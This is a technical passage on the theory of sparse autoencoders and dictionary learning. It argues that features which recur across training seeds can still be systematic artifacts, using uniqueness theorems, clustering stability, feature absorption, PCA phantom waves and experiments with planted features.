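Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition and enough varied data leave only one solution, up to reordering and rescaling. A single set of k·C(m,k)² k-sparse codes is varied enough for every m-column dictionary A that satisfies the spark condition, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m columns. If another dictionary B with m columns exactly reconstructs the data A generates from these codes, also using k-sparse codes, then B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled, and the codes match in the same way. The theorem doesn't assume that B satisfies the spark condition.

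For k = 1, the proof needs only one sample along each column of A. B has to reconstruct each sample from a single column, so every column of A is parallel to some column of B. Two columns of A can't be parallel to the same column of B, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. The columns of A and B therefore match one to one.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer first match subspaces. For each choice of k columns of A, the data include k·C(m,k) samples that combine exactly those columns. B has only C(m,k) sets of k columns, so at least k of the samples combine the same set of B's columns. Those samples are linearly independent, so the two sets of columns span the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the columns. With k = 2, for example, the plane through columns 1 and 2 meets the plane through columns 1 and 3 only along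 column 1.

The number of samples grows explosively with k:

| Result | Sufficient number of samples | m = 16, k = 2 | m = 16,384, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed codes | k·C(m,k)² | 28,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths for every choice of k columns | (k+1)·C(m,k) | 360 | about 10¹⁸² |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | m(k−1)·C(m,k) + m | 1,936 | about 10¹⁸⁷ |

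Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on about 10¹⁰ activation vectors, fewer than these theorems require. The required counts are sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so the shortfall doesn't show that real dictionaries are ambiguous. However, the theorems don't prove that an SAE of realistic size has a unique solution.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to imperfect reconstruction. If B reconstructs every sample to within a small enough error ε, each column of A is within a constant times ε of a suitably rescaled counterpart in B. They also show that the data needn't include every combination of k columns, as long as the combinations that contain a given column have no other column in common.

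Their theorem also covers a dictionary that is too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. For k of 2 or more, the number of true columns guaranteed to be recovered falls by at least one for every surplus column in B. If 16 true columns generated the data and B has 20, that number is at most 12. If B has twice as many columns as the true dictionary, it is zero.

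### Whether training reaches the solution

A uniqueness theorem describes the solutions that fit the data. It does not guarantee that an algorithm will find one, because training can stop at a local optimum that reconstructs the data badly.

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) answer both questions for square dictionaries, which have as many columns as the data have dimensions, n. They assume that A is invertible, that there is no noise, and that each entry of F is nonzero independently with the same small probability. The solution is then unique with high probability once the number of samples exceeds a constant times n log n. This is far below the combinatorial counts because the support of each code (the set of its nonzero positions) is random.

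Their algorithm works with the rows of F, each of which records one feature's strength across all samples. Because A is invertible, every row of F is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Adding two rows of F usually gives a row with more nonzero entries, so the rows of F are the sparsest of these weighted sums. The algorithm looks for them by solving a series of linear programs. It recovers A and F exactly, with high probability, if samples have up to about √n active features and there are on the order of n² log² n samples. A linear program has no inferior local optima, so random starting weights don't matter. But SAEs are used because of superposition, where there are more features than dimensions, and a square dictionary can't represent that.

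*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) allows dictionaries with more columns than dimensions. The dictionary must be incoherent, meaning that the cosine between any two columns is at most μ/√n for a small μ. Supports must be close to random, so that features don't appear together much more often than they would by chance. The nonzero strengths must have mean zero, have magnitudes bounded away from zero, and be independent given the support.

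Under these assumptions, two samples that share a feature tend to have a larger inner product than two that don't. Arora and colleagues link pairs of samples with large inner products and find overlapping clusters, one for each feature. Within a cluster, the data vary most along that feature's direction, which gives a first estimate that the algorithm then refines. For 4,096 columns and k = 4, their formula gives about 9 million samples, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

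SAEs often exceed the limit on k, which is at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n). With 768 dimensions, √n/log n is only about 4, but SAEs on layers of that size often use a k of 32 or more. Their activations are also never negative, so they can't average zero.

Neither algorithm resembles SAE training, which starts with a random dictionary and improves it step by step. Arora and colleagues explain that guarantees for such methods are hard to prove because the first guess may be so far from the true dictionary that the codes computed from it are meaningless. They describe a parallel result in which a method that alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary converges if it starts close enough to the true dictionary. Because this result assumes a close start, it can't explain why random starts would agree.

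*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* comes closest to doing so. Its convergence theorem covers a simplified SAE trained by gradient steps from random weights. With enough latents, at least one starts unusually close to each feature. That latent fires mostly when the feature is present, so each update turns it further toward the feature, and after a fixed number of steps the cosine similarity between them is nearly 1. A new seed changes which latent starts closest to the feature but not the direction that latent ends up with.

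The theorem assumes that the features are random Gaussian directions, that a bounded number are active at once, and that they appear about equally often. The proof also requires the number of latents to be at least roughly the cube of the number of features, because it treats the latents as if they learned independently. About three latents per feature were enough in the paper's simulations, where latents that had learned a feature kept others from learning it again.

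The theorem leaves an important gap in the argument from recurrence. It shows that every true feature has a latent, but not that every latent represents a true feature. Almost all the latents in the proof are surplus, and the theorem doesn't rule out some of them converging on the same wrong direction in every run.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the optimal SAE rather than how it is trained. Their SAE uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder, with no offsets or L1 penalty. If it has as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions have positive cosine similarity, the optimum becomes unique and recovers the features as they become extremely sparse. In this limit, an input almost never contains two features, so the problem is close to the k = 1 case above.

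At ordinary sparsity, an SAE with a correct dictionary can still return the wrong feature strengths. In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Comparing decoder directions between seeds would not reveal this error.

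### Do TopK SAEs meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. They argue that training encourages all the theorem's conditions, because TopK makes the codes k-sparse, the loss pushes the reconstruction error toward zero, and the encoder learns to invert the decoder. If these conditions hold and the data are varied enough, two SAEs trained on the same data must have the same dictionary, up to order and scale.

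The SAE's codes satisfy the sparsity premise by construction, but the data must also be k-sparse in the true dictionary. The number of features active on a token is unknown and presumably varies. Song and colleagues set k to the planted value in their synthetic tests, where TopK dictionaries agreed closely.

SAEs clearly do not meet the condition of zero reconstruction error. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on a layer of Pythia 160M. They scaled each activation vector to length 1, and the mean squared error was 0.166, so the unreconstructed part was typically about 40% as long as the activation vector. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows some error, but only if it stays within a small bound for every sample, and nobody has shown that errors of this size do.

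The encoder premise is the most interesting, because it can't hold exactly. Song and colleagues define it as a round trip: decoding any k-sparse code f and encoding the result must return f. They prove that this implies the spark condition. If two codes gave the same activation vector, the encoder would have to return both of them, which no function can do. The proof is correct. But for a standard TopK encoder with weight matrix W, the premise has a further consequence:

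```
TopK(W A f) = f for every k-sparse f
→ restricted to any k latents, W A is the identity
→ if k ≥ 2, all diagonal entries of W A are 1 and all others are 0
→ W A = I, so there are at most as many latents as dimensions
```

SAEs have more latents than dimensions, so the round trip is impossible for k of 2 or more. For example, suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 and the encoder uses the same directions as its rows. Decoding and re-encoding the code (1, 1) then gives (1.1, 1.1). Different encoder rows could correct this pair, but no choice of rows can correct every pair at once, even with an offset added to the encoder.

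The same algebra shows that a TopK SAE cannot meet the zero-error premise on data as varied as the uniqueness theorem requires. If it did, it would have the true dictionary and codes, so its encoder would have to satisfy WA = I, which is impossible. Song and colleagues do list the effect of the encoder's limitations on consistency as an open question.

Nelson and colleagues tested a more powerful encoder, which refines its code over five steps. On noiseless synthetic data, it cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the mean cosine between matched latents from different seeds from 0.93 to 0.999. The encoder was therefore the main obstacle in the synthetic case. On Pythia 160M, the same change lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimization. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations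 aren't sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, in which case there would be no true dictionary for even a perfect optimizer to find.

Correlated features are a problem for every theorem in this section that allows several features to be active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires that the fraction of its inputs a feature shares with any other feature be well below 1/√n, where n here is the number of features. With 16,384 features, that means well below 0.8%. A feature for French articles, such as "le" and "la", would presumably share nearly all its inputs with a feature for French text.

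Such a pair also breaks uniqueness. If the article feature never appears without the French feature, a dictionary can replace the article direction with a mixture of the two and lower the French latent's activation to compensate. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and activates no extra latent. The data therefore don't determine which mixture the SAE learns, but its objective may lead every run to the same one.

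Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem with more realistic conditions. It requires well-separated directions only among latents that are active in the samples, not among all possible combinations. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, two SAEs that meet the conditions converge on the same dictionary and codes. But the theorem also requires a low error on practically every input, and it does not apply to the French example, because any two inputs that share the article feature also share the French feature.

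### From agreement back to truth

Together, the theorems support the claim that if the activations are sparse combinations of a suitable dictionary, the data are varied enough, and every run reconstructs the activations accurately with the right number of latents, then all the runs recover that same dictionary.

If two runs disagree by more than the theorems allow, at least one condition has failed, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Two runs can also agree when a condition fails, as the ultra-rare latents show.

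Song and colleagues say their guarantee of consistency holds "even in the absence of any ground truth information". This is an advantage for reproducibility, as they present it, but if runs can be certain to agree without any assumption about a true dictionary, their agreement can't establish that there is one. Nelson and colleagues are more careful. They define identifiability as agreement between runs and call it a prerequisite for recovering the true features, and they say nobody can check that recovery without access to those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise recommends reporting stability across seeds while describing SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

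Garfinkle and Hillar note that a researcher can sometimes confirm uniqueness from a single solution by checking that its dictionary and codes meet the theorem's conditions. In those cases, no second seed is needed. Confirming uniqueness would show that the activations have only one sparse description of a given size, but not that later layers of the network use the dictionary's directions.

When their conditions hold, the theorems imply that a true feature's chance of recurring, one term in the likelihood ratio from the first section, is close to 1. But they don't limit the chance that a systematic artifact recurs.

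## Theory: why every run can converge on the same wrong feature

Statisticians studying clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups, found earlier that recurrence can mislead. The right number of groups is usually unknown, so a popular method is to cluster several random samples and pick the number for which the results agree best. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that for large samples this agreement depends mainly on whether the algorithm's objective has a single best solution. That solution can still group the data wrongly, just as the solution that minimizes an SAE's loss can contain the wrong features.

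### Three stable clusters in data that have two

The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, which are placed to minimize the average squared distance from a point to its centre. Ben-David and colleagues measure how far apart two clusterings are by the probability that two random points share a cluster in one but not in the other. They call an algorithm stable if the expected distance between its clusterings of two independent samples goes to zero as the samples grow.

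Their theorem covers any algorithm that minimizes a cost on its sample and whose result approaches the lowest possible cost on the whole distribution. If the cost has a unique minimizer C*, the algorithm is stable. The proof is short. Because C* is unique, any clustering whose cost is within some small ε of the minimum lies within a small distance η of C*. With enough data, the algorithm gets within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Two runs that are both close to C* are close to each other, so:

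```
expected distance between two runs ≤ 2(η + δ)
```

Larger samples allow η and δ to be as small as one likes. The proof nowhere assumes that C* is correct.

In their one-dimensional example, the data are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and k is 3. Two of the three centres have to share an interval, so the best centres are either 2, 13 and 15 or 1, 3 and 14. If each interval holds half the data, the two options fit the data equally well. Which one is chosen then depends on random variation in the sample, so the clustering is unstable.

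Ben-David and colleagues then move a little of the weight to the right-hand interval. Suppose the left one holds 49% of the data. Evenly spread points on an interval of length L have an average squared distance of L²/12 from its centre, so the costs are:

```
split the right interval:   0.49 × 4/3 + 0.51 × 1/3 = 0.823
split the left interval:    0.49 × 1/3 + 0.51 × 4/3 = 0.843
```

The cost now has a unique minimizer, so k = 3 is stable, even though the boundary at 14 cuts through the middle of evenly spread data. More data strengthens the agreement. By a rough calculation, two samples of 100 points split different intervals about half the time, while two samples of 100,000 almost never do.

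Data spread evenly from 0 to 1 contain no clusters, yet every k is stable, because for each k the clustering objective has one best solution, k intervals of equal width. Ben-David and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in the data make an algorithm unstable, though real data are rarely perfectly symmetric. They also conjecture that any tie for the best solution makes an algorithm unstable.

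### Jitter and jumps

Shamir and Tishby, in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, defend the method by analyzing how fast the disagreement shrinks, which is roughly like 1/√m for m data points. Multiplied by √m, the disagreement settles to a distribution that depends on k, so a large difference between two values of k remains detectable however large the sample. If one k is 100 times less stable than another on this scale, their bound implies that a simple test ranks the two wrongly at most about 14% of the time in large samples.

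The scaled disagreement tends to be high when boundaries run through dense regions. In the example with two intervals, the boundary for k = 2 lies in the empty gap, so its scaled disagreement is zero, and the comparison would correctly favour 2 over 3. But Shamir and Tishby stress that their result is about finding the most stable model, which may not be a good one. In one simulation, k = 2 was the most stable choice even though the data had three separate groups, one of them further from the others. The refinement also requires rival models to compare, and a researcher looking at a single recurring latent has none.

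von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, points out that the theorem assumes an ideal algorithm that always finds the lowest cost. Real k-means starts from random centres and can stop at a local optimum. Its results can therefore differ in two ways. They jitter when the same solution shifts slightly from sample to sample, and they jump when different starts lead to different solutions. With two well-separated bell curves, k = 3 and a starting scheme that puts at least one centre in each curve, about half the runs split the first curve and half split the second. Here random starts do reveal that k is too large, and von Luxburg calls the claim that every k is stable an artifact of the idealized setting.

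The defence fails when k is too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with k = 2 and three groups centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). If the groups are equally large, the real algorithm merges the top two almost every time. If the group at (5, 7) holds 60% of the data and the others 20% each, some runs merge the top two and others the left two. The results differ because group sizes affect how much a merge increases the k-means objective. Merging two groups that hold shares p and q of the data and lie a distance D apart increases it by pq/(p + q) × D².

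| Shares of the data | Cost of merging the top two | Cost of merging the left two |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 16.7 | 32.7 |
| 20%, 20% and 60% | 15.0 | 19.6 |

The wrong merger recurs when it is far cheaper than its rival, and the runs start to disagree when the costs are closer.

Two SAEs that differ only in their starting weights are trained on the same data, so comparing them tests whether a feature depends on those weights. An artifact passes this test if it lowers the loss and training reaches it from most starting weights.

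### Merging two features lowers the L1 cost

In the previous section's example, French articles appear only in French text, and the L1 penalty, not the data, determines which mixture of the two features an SAE learns. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for French text and b is the direction for articles. An ordinary French token has the activation vector a, and an article has a + b.

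An SAE with one latent for each feature codes an article with two activations of 1. A latent along the merged direction m = (a + b)/√2 can code it alone:

```
separate:   a + b = 1·a + 1·b     L1 cost 2
merged:     a + b = √2·m          L1 cost √2 ≈ 1.41
```

A ReLU encoder with zero offsets can produce the merged code while still coding ordinary French tokens correctly:

```
latent 1:   f₁ = ReLU((a − b)·x)     decoder a
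latent 2:   f₂ = ReLU(√2 b·x)        decoder m

x = a:       f₁ = 1,  f₂ = 0      output a
x = a + b:   f₁ = 0,  f₂ = √2     output a + b
```

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged one by about 0.59λ per article. No other code for a + b has a smaller sum of activations. Decoder directions have length 1, so the activations must sum to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, and they reach that minimum only if every active latent points along it. If most tokens contain neither feature, which keeps the SAE's shared offset near zero, the two-latent dictionary with the lowest loss consists of a and m. It is unique up to order, so every run that minimizes the loss must learn it.

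The first latent then looks like a detector for French text but never fires on "le" or "la". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead.

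They also proved that absorption lowers the L1 cost step by step. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving, but the argument also works at length 1. Let δ run from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption):

```
latent 1:   encoder a − δb          decoder a
latent 2:   encoder √(1 + δ²) b     decoder (b + δa)/√(1 + δ²)

L1 cost of a + b:   (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)
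```

| δ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 cost | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction stays exact throughout while the loss keeps falling, so the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, and a run that started with the true features would drift away from them.

The merged dictionary can be right for one network and wrong for another that produces the same activations. One network might store "French" along a and "article" along b as separate facts, and add the two directions when both apply. The merged dictionary would describe this network wrongly. Another network might store "French, but not an article" along a and "French article" along a + b, as alternatives, and the dictionary would describe it correctly. Because their activations are the same, both networks would yield the same dictionary under any seed.

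Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the more general rule that an optimal L1 dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another is on. The rule follows from a condition that links the cosine between two decoder directions to the values one latent takes while the other is off. If "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, the condition holds only for a cosine of 1, which would make the two latents identical. The SAE can meet the condition by splitting "dog" into breeds or by absorption, where the general latent means "dog, but not a labrador".

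Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations of the theory's conditions on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The theory leaves out the encoder and gives only necessary conditions, but the check suggests that real SAEs come close to meeting the conditions the loss imposes. So the absence of nested latents in a dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts, even if that absence recurs across many seeds.

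Other sparsity rules have a similar effect. In a TopK SAE, a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, which frees a place for something else. Some SAEs charge a fixed price λ for each active latent, known as an L0 penalty. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out when such a penalty favours replacing several related features, such as "apple" and "pear", with one shared direction for fruit. If j of them are active and each has a part of its own of size α, the shared direction is cheaper when

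```
λ > α² j/(j − 1)
```

This formula follows from comparing the loss with separate latents to the loss with a shared one. Separate latents add jλ, while a shared latent adds λ plus an error of jα² for the parts it leaves out. The threshold is 2α² for two active features and about 1.1α² for ten, so merging lowers the loss at a smaller λ when many related features appear together. Zhang calls this absorption too, though here the general feature absorbs the specific ones.

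### When merging stops paying

Absorption becomes costly if b also occurs alone, as when an English sentence quotes a French article. To reconstruct b from a and m, the SAE would need a negative amount of a, which ReLU doesn't allow. Suppose a share q of tokens contain both features and a share r contain b alone. A small amount of absorption δ saves about λqδ in penalty and adds about rδ² in error. The sum is lowest at:

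```
δ ≈ λq / (2r)     as long as this is well below 1
```

If b appears alone in one of every 20 occurrences and λ is 0.01, δ is about 0.1, and the second latent's decoder tilts about 5 degrees toward a. If λ is 0.1 instead, absorption is complete. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, trained SAEs showed the same change from weak to strong absorption when the penalty rose.

Even a partial tilt is systematic, because it depends on the penalty and the data, not the starting weights. Matching by cosine would hardly detect it, because even after full absorption the cosine between m and the true direction b is 0.707, just above the usual threshold of 0.7.

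Variation in strength also limits absorption. A merged latent fixes the ratio of a to b, so if that ratio changes between tokens, the first latent has to fire weakly as a correction, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. Using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder rules out the merged solution, which needs a − b in the encoder and a in the decoder, but it makes the code less sparse.

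A larger dictionary can make merging attractive again, even for unrelated features. With a third latent, an SAE can keep a and b and add m for the tokens that contain both. The forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes an encoder that makes this possible. It reads a + b and subtracts a fixed amount, so that neither feature can activate the latent alone. With decoder directions of length 1, it becomes:

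```
f₃ = ReLU(√2 (a + b)·x − √2)

x = a:  0      x = b:  0      x = a + b:  √2
```

The encoder for a then has to subtract b, and the encoder for b has to subtract a, so that neither latent fires when the merged one does. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that fires in place of "red" and "triangle". For unrelated features, each combination needs an extra latent, so the number of mergers depends on the size of the dictionary. A nested pair needs no extra latent, because its tokens contain either a alone or a + b.

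Dorrell analyzes the limiting case, in which there are N data points and at least N(N + 1)/2 latents. The problem can then be rewritten as a convex one, where every local optimum is a global optimum, so no run can get stuck at an inferior solution. For the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, this would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. One optimal dictionary in this regime gives each data point its own latent, except that points on the same ray can share one, so perfect training would reproduce the data set instead of finding its parts.

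### Degeneracies that scatter the runs

Other wrong solutions would show up as disagreement between seeds. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study a loss that contains only the reconstruction error, and they assume features are so rare that inputs with more than one have little effect. The loss is then zero exactly when the SAE returns each true feature direction unchanged. They show that an SAE can do this even when none of its latents matches a true feature.

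A small case shows how. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), each always appearing alone:

```
encoder rows:      (2, 1) and (1, 2)
decoder columns:   (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3)

x = (1, 0):   f = (2, 1)   output (1, 0)
x = (0, 1):   f = (1, 2)   output (0, 1)
```

Reconstruction is perfect, but both latents fire on both features. Any other invertible encoder with positive entries also reconstructs perfectly when its inverse is the decoder. All these solutions have zero loss and zero gradient, so training stops at whichever one it reaches, which depends largely on the starting weights. Adding an L1 penalty would favor the true features here, although the same penalty creates the wrong feature in nested data. With decoder columns scaled to length 1, the code above has an L1 norm of √5, or about 2.24, per input, compared with 1 for the true features.

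Tang and colleagues also give an example in which training gets stuck at a positive loss. The true features are the same two, and the SAE keeps only its largest activation:

```
latent 1:   encoder (1, 1)     decoder (1/2, 1/2)
latent 2:   encoder (0, 0)     decoder (0, 0)
```

The output is (1/2, 1/2) for both features. Each contributes a squared error of 1/2, so the loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. The two errors, (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2), cancel in the decoder's gradient. Both are perpendicular to the decoder direction, so the encoder's gradient is zero too. The second latent is dead, so it gets no gradient either.

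A second seed would probably expose this trap. The loss is also 1 for any encoder row w with two positive entries, if the decoder is w divided by its squared length. With w = (2, 1), for example, the errors on the two features are 0.2 and 0.8. The live latent can therefore stop anywhere between the two features, and runs caught in the trap would seldom stop in the same place. This is true only if the two features have equal weight in the loss. If the first is more common, the latent drifts toward it from any of these positions. These runs then all learn the same true feature and miss the other one.

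Tang and colleagues prove that such a trap exists for every division of the features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent gets two or more features. At these points, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Ten perpendicular features allow 115,974 such divisions, so training runs from random starts can stop at many different points.

The theorem on absorption shows that an encoder able to assign each family of concepts to one latent can also split off a single member. But the theorem's loss has no sparsity term, so it doesn't explain why all runs would split off the same member, which is instead explained by the L1 penalty.

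Features vary across seeds when the starting weights determine which solution training reaches, as they do when the loss has flat valleys or many separate local minima. When the slope of the loss leads most starts to the same solution, the same wrong feature can appear in most runs. The L1 penalty creates this slope in absorption, and probably did for the ultra-rare latents. Between these extremes, two equally good wrong solutions would each appear in about half the runs, so a reappearance probability of 0.5 can reflect a tie rather than a feature that is half-way to being real.

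### Waves in data that don't oscillate

Older methods for splitting data into components have produced artifacts that recur even more reliably. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It needs no random start, and its solution is unique as long as no two directions have the same variance.

Suppose each data point is a smooth, random signal measured at n evenly spaced places around a circle. Suppose also that the signal is stationary, meaning that the covariance between two places is a function c(g) of the gap g between them and nothing else. Applying the covariance matrix to a cosine wave gives the same wave back, multiplied by a number:

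```
Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(θj) = [Σ_g c(g) cos(θg)] cos(θi),     θ = 2πk/n
```

This holds because the covariance is the same in both directions, c(g) = c(−g). Cosine waves are therefore principal components, and the number in brackets is the variance along each of them. With four places and covariances of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at gaps of 0, 1 and 2, the results are:

| Component | Shape | Variance |
|---|---|---|
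| constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| slow wave | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| fast wave | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

Slow waves come first because neighbouring places have similar values. The signal needn't contain any rhythm. Smoothed noise is enough.

Novembre and Stephens (2008) made this point about genetics in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*. Researchers had mapped the principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, without any large expansion, and got similar patterns. Shinn (2023) describes the equivalent problem for time series, including recordings of brain activity, in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*.

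These waves reappear in new samples and in data on unrelated subjects, which is a much harder test than a new seed. They reflect the fact that similarity falls with distance, but it is a mistake to infer a separate process behind each wave.

Symmetry also affects whether components match across samples. On a circle, the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) has the same variance as its shifted copy (0, 1, 0, −1), so PCA can return either one or any mixture of them. Components from two samples can therefore have the same frequency but a cosine near zero. On a line, the ends break this shift symmetry, so the leading patterns after the overall average are usually a gradient from one end to the other and then a hump in the middle, and these tend to match from sample to sample.

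### Components that grow and cancel

Tensors are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions, such as people by questions by dates. A common method called PARAFAC approximates a three-dimensional tensor by a sum of a few products u⊗v⊗w. Each product combines three vectors, and its entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. For some tensors, no best approximation of this kind exists.

Let x and y be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and take the tensor

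```
T = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x
```

T can't be written exactly with fewer than three terms. But two terms can come as close as one likes:

```
n (x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)  −  n x⊗x⊗x
```

The first product expands to n x⊗x⊗x, plus T, plus terms that shrink as n grows. The second term cancels n x⊗x⊗x.

| n | Size of each term | Cosine between the terms | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | −0.985 | 0.17 |
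| 100 | about 100 | −0.99985 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | −0.9999985 | 0.0017 |

A larger n always gives a better fit, so a program that keeps lowering the error never reaches a final answer. The two terms grow without limit and come closer to cancelling.

Any run that brings the error close to zero must approach the same pair of opposite directions, along x⊗x⊗x and its negative. Runs that stop at different values of n still agree closely, since the first terms at n = 10 and n = 100 have a cosine of about 0.99. Yet the feature they share is perpendicular to the data, because the inner product of T with x⊗x⊗x is zero.

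A random tensor can lack a best approximation with a given number of terms. In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, de Silva and Lim (2008) prove that no real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor that needs three terms has a best two-term approximation, and that such tensors fill a region of positive volume.

An L1 penalty would stop this runaway in an SAE, because it penalizes large activations even when they cancel each other. In PARAFAC, a single run can reveal the problem, since its terms are far larger than the tensor they describe and point in nearly opposite directions, and a second run would only reproduce those terms.

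## Experiments with planted features

Researchers can't check whether the features that recur in a language model are the true ones, but they can with artificial activations built from features they chose. In such experiments, SAEs that recover the planted features also agree across seeds. In other experiments, real structure fails to recur. SAEs can also learn wrong features because of their settings, but the experiments that showed this did not measure whether the wrong features recur.

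### Scoring agreement and recovery separately

The researcher draws a dictionary A of random directions and many sparse codes f, and multiplies A by each code to get an activation vector x = Af. The researcher then trains several SAEs on these vectors, each with a different seed. The recovery score measures how closely an SAE's dictionary matches A, and the agreement score measures how closely the dictionaries of two SAEs match each other.

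The two scores are related. Suppose that latents from two runs each have a cosine of r with the same planted direction. Each latent is then a mixture of that direction and an error perpendicular to it. If c is the cosine between the two errors, then:

```
agreement = r² + (1 − r²) c
```

If the errors are unrelated, c is about zero and agreement is about r², which is below the recovery r. If both runs make the same error, c is 1 and agreement is perfect, however poor the recovery. With r = 0.8, agreement is about 0.64 in the first case and 1 in the second. Agreement well above recovery is a sign of a systematic artifact, but only an experiment with planted features can reveal this gap.

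### Agreement when the settings match the data

Song and colleagues planted 16 features as random directions in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 activation vectors. Each vector combined three randomly chosen features, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. They trained TopK SAEs and standard (L1-penalized) SAEs from five seeds. Every SAE had 16 latents, and the TopK SAEs used the correct k of 3.

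The TopK SAEs recovered the planted dictionary with a mean cosine of 0.97 under one-to-one matching, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAEs. For both designs, agreement between seeds followed recovery during training and ended at a similar value.

This is a rare case that easily meets the conditions of the uniqueness theorem for random strengths. Random directions in 8 dimensions satisfy the spark condition for k = 3. The theorem requires four samples for each of the 560 possible combinations of three features, and this data set has about 89 per combination. The planted dictionary is therefore the only exact solution, and TopK training came close to it from every start.

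The standard SAEs learned very little about the planted directions, less than their score suggests. By a rough estimate, two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, because there are few dimensions and the matching procedure picks the best pairing.

The comparison may also be unfair to standard SAEs. About half the planted strengths are negative, and a ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a standard SAE would need two latents for each feature. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proofs keeps negative values. If their experiments used the same encoder, some of the gap comes from how the SAEs handle negative values rather than how they enforce sparsity.

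### Where the tracking loosens

Song and colleagues then gave TopK SAEs too many or too few latents, with k = 8:

| Planted features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with too many latents can contain every planted feature and still look unstable across runs. It learns several good approximations of the same feature, and runs differ in which ones they learn. The scoring widens the gap between recovery and agreement, because recovery counts only the 80 latents matched to planted features, while agreement counts all 160. If the 80 matched latents agreed at 0.95, the other 80 would have to average 0.59 to give an overall score of 0.77.

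With too few latents, both scores fall, and chance accounts for much of what remains of them. In a version of this test with 20 dimensions, recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62. By a rough estimate, a random dictionary would score nearly 0.7 for recovery and a little over 0.5 for agreement. Chance recovery is higher because each latent can match any of 800 planted features but only 80 latents in the other run.

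Song and colleagues also divided the 800 features into equal clusters. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665 while recovery stayed near 0.74. So agreement can improve without the dictionary matching the true features any better.

The case with 100 clusters also tests the recovery score. Each cluster contains eight features and k is eight, so if every activation draws its features from one cluster, as in the other clustered tests, it uses all eight features in that cluster. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the planted directions from other directions in the space they span. Recovery was still 0.746, which suggests that the score is not very informative in this setting.

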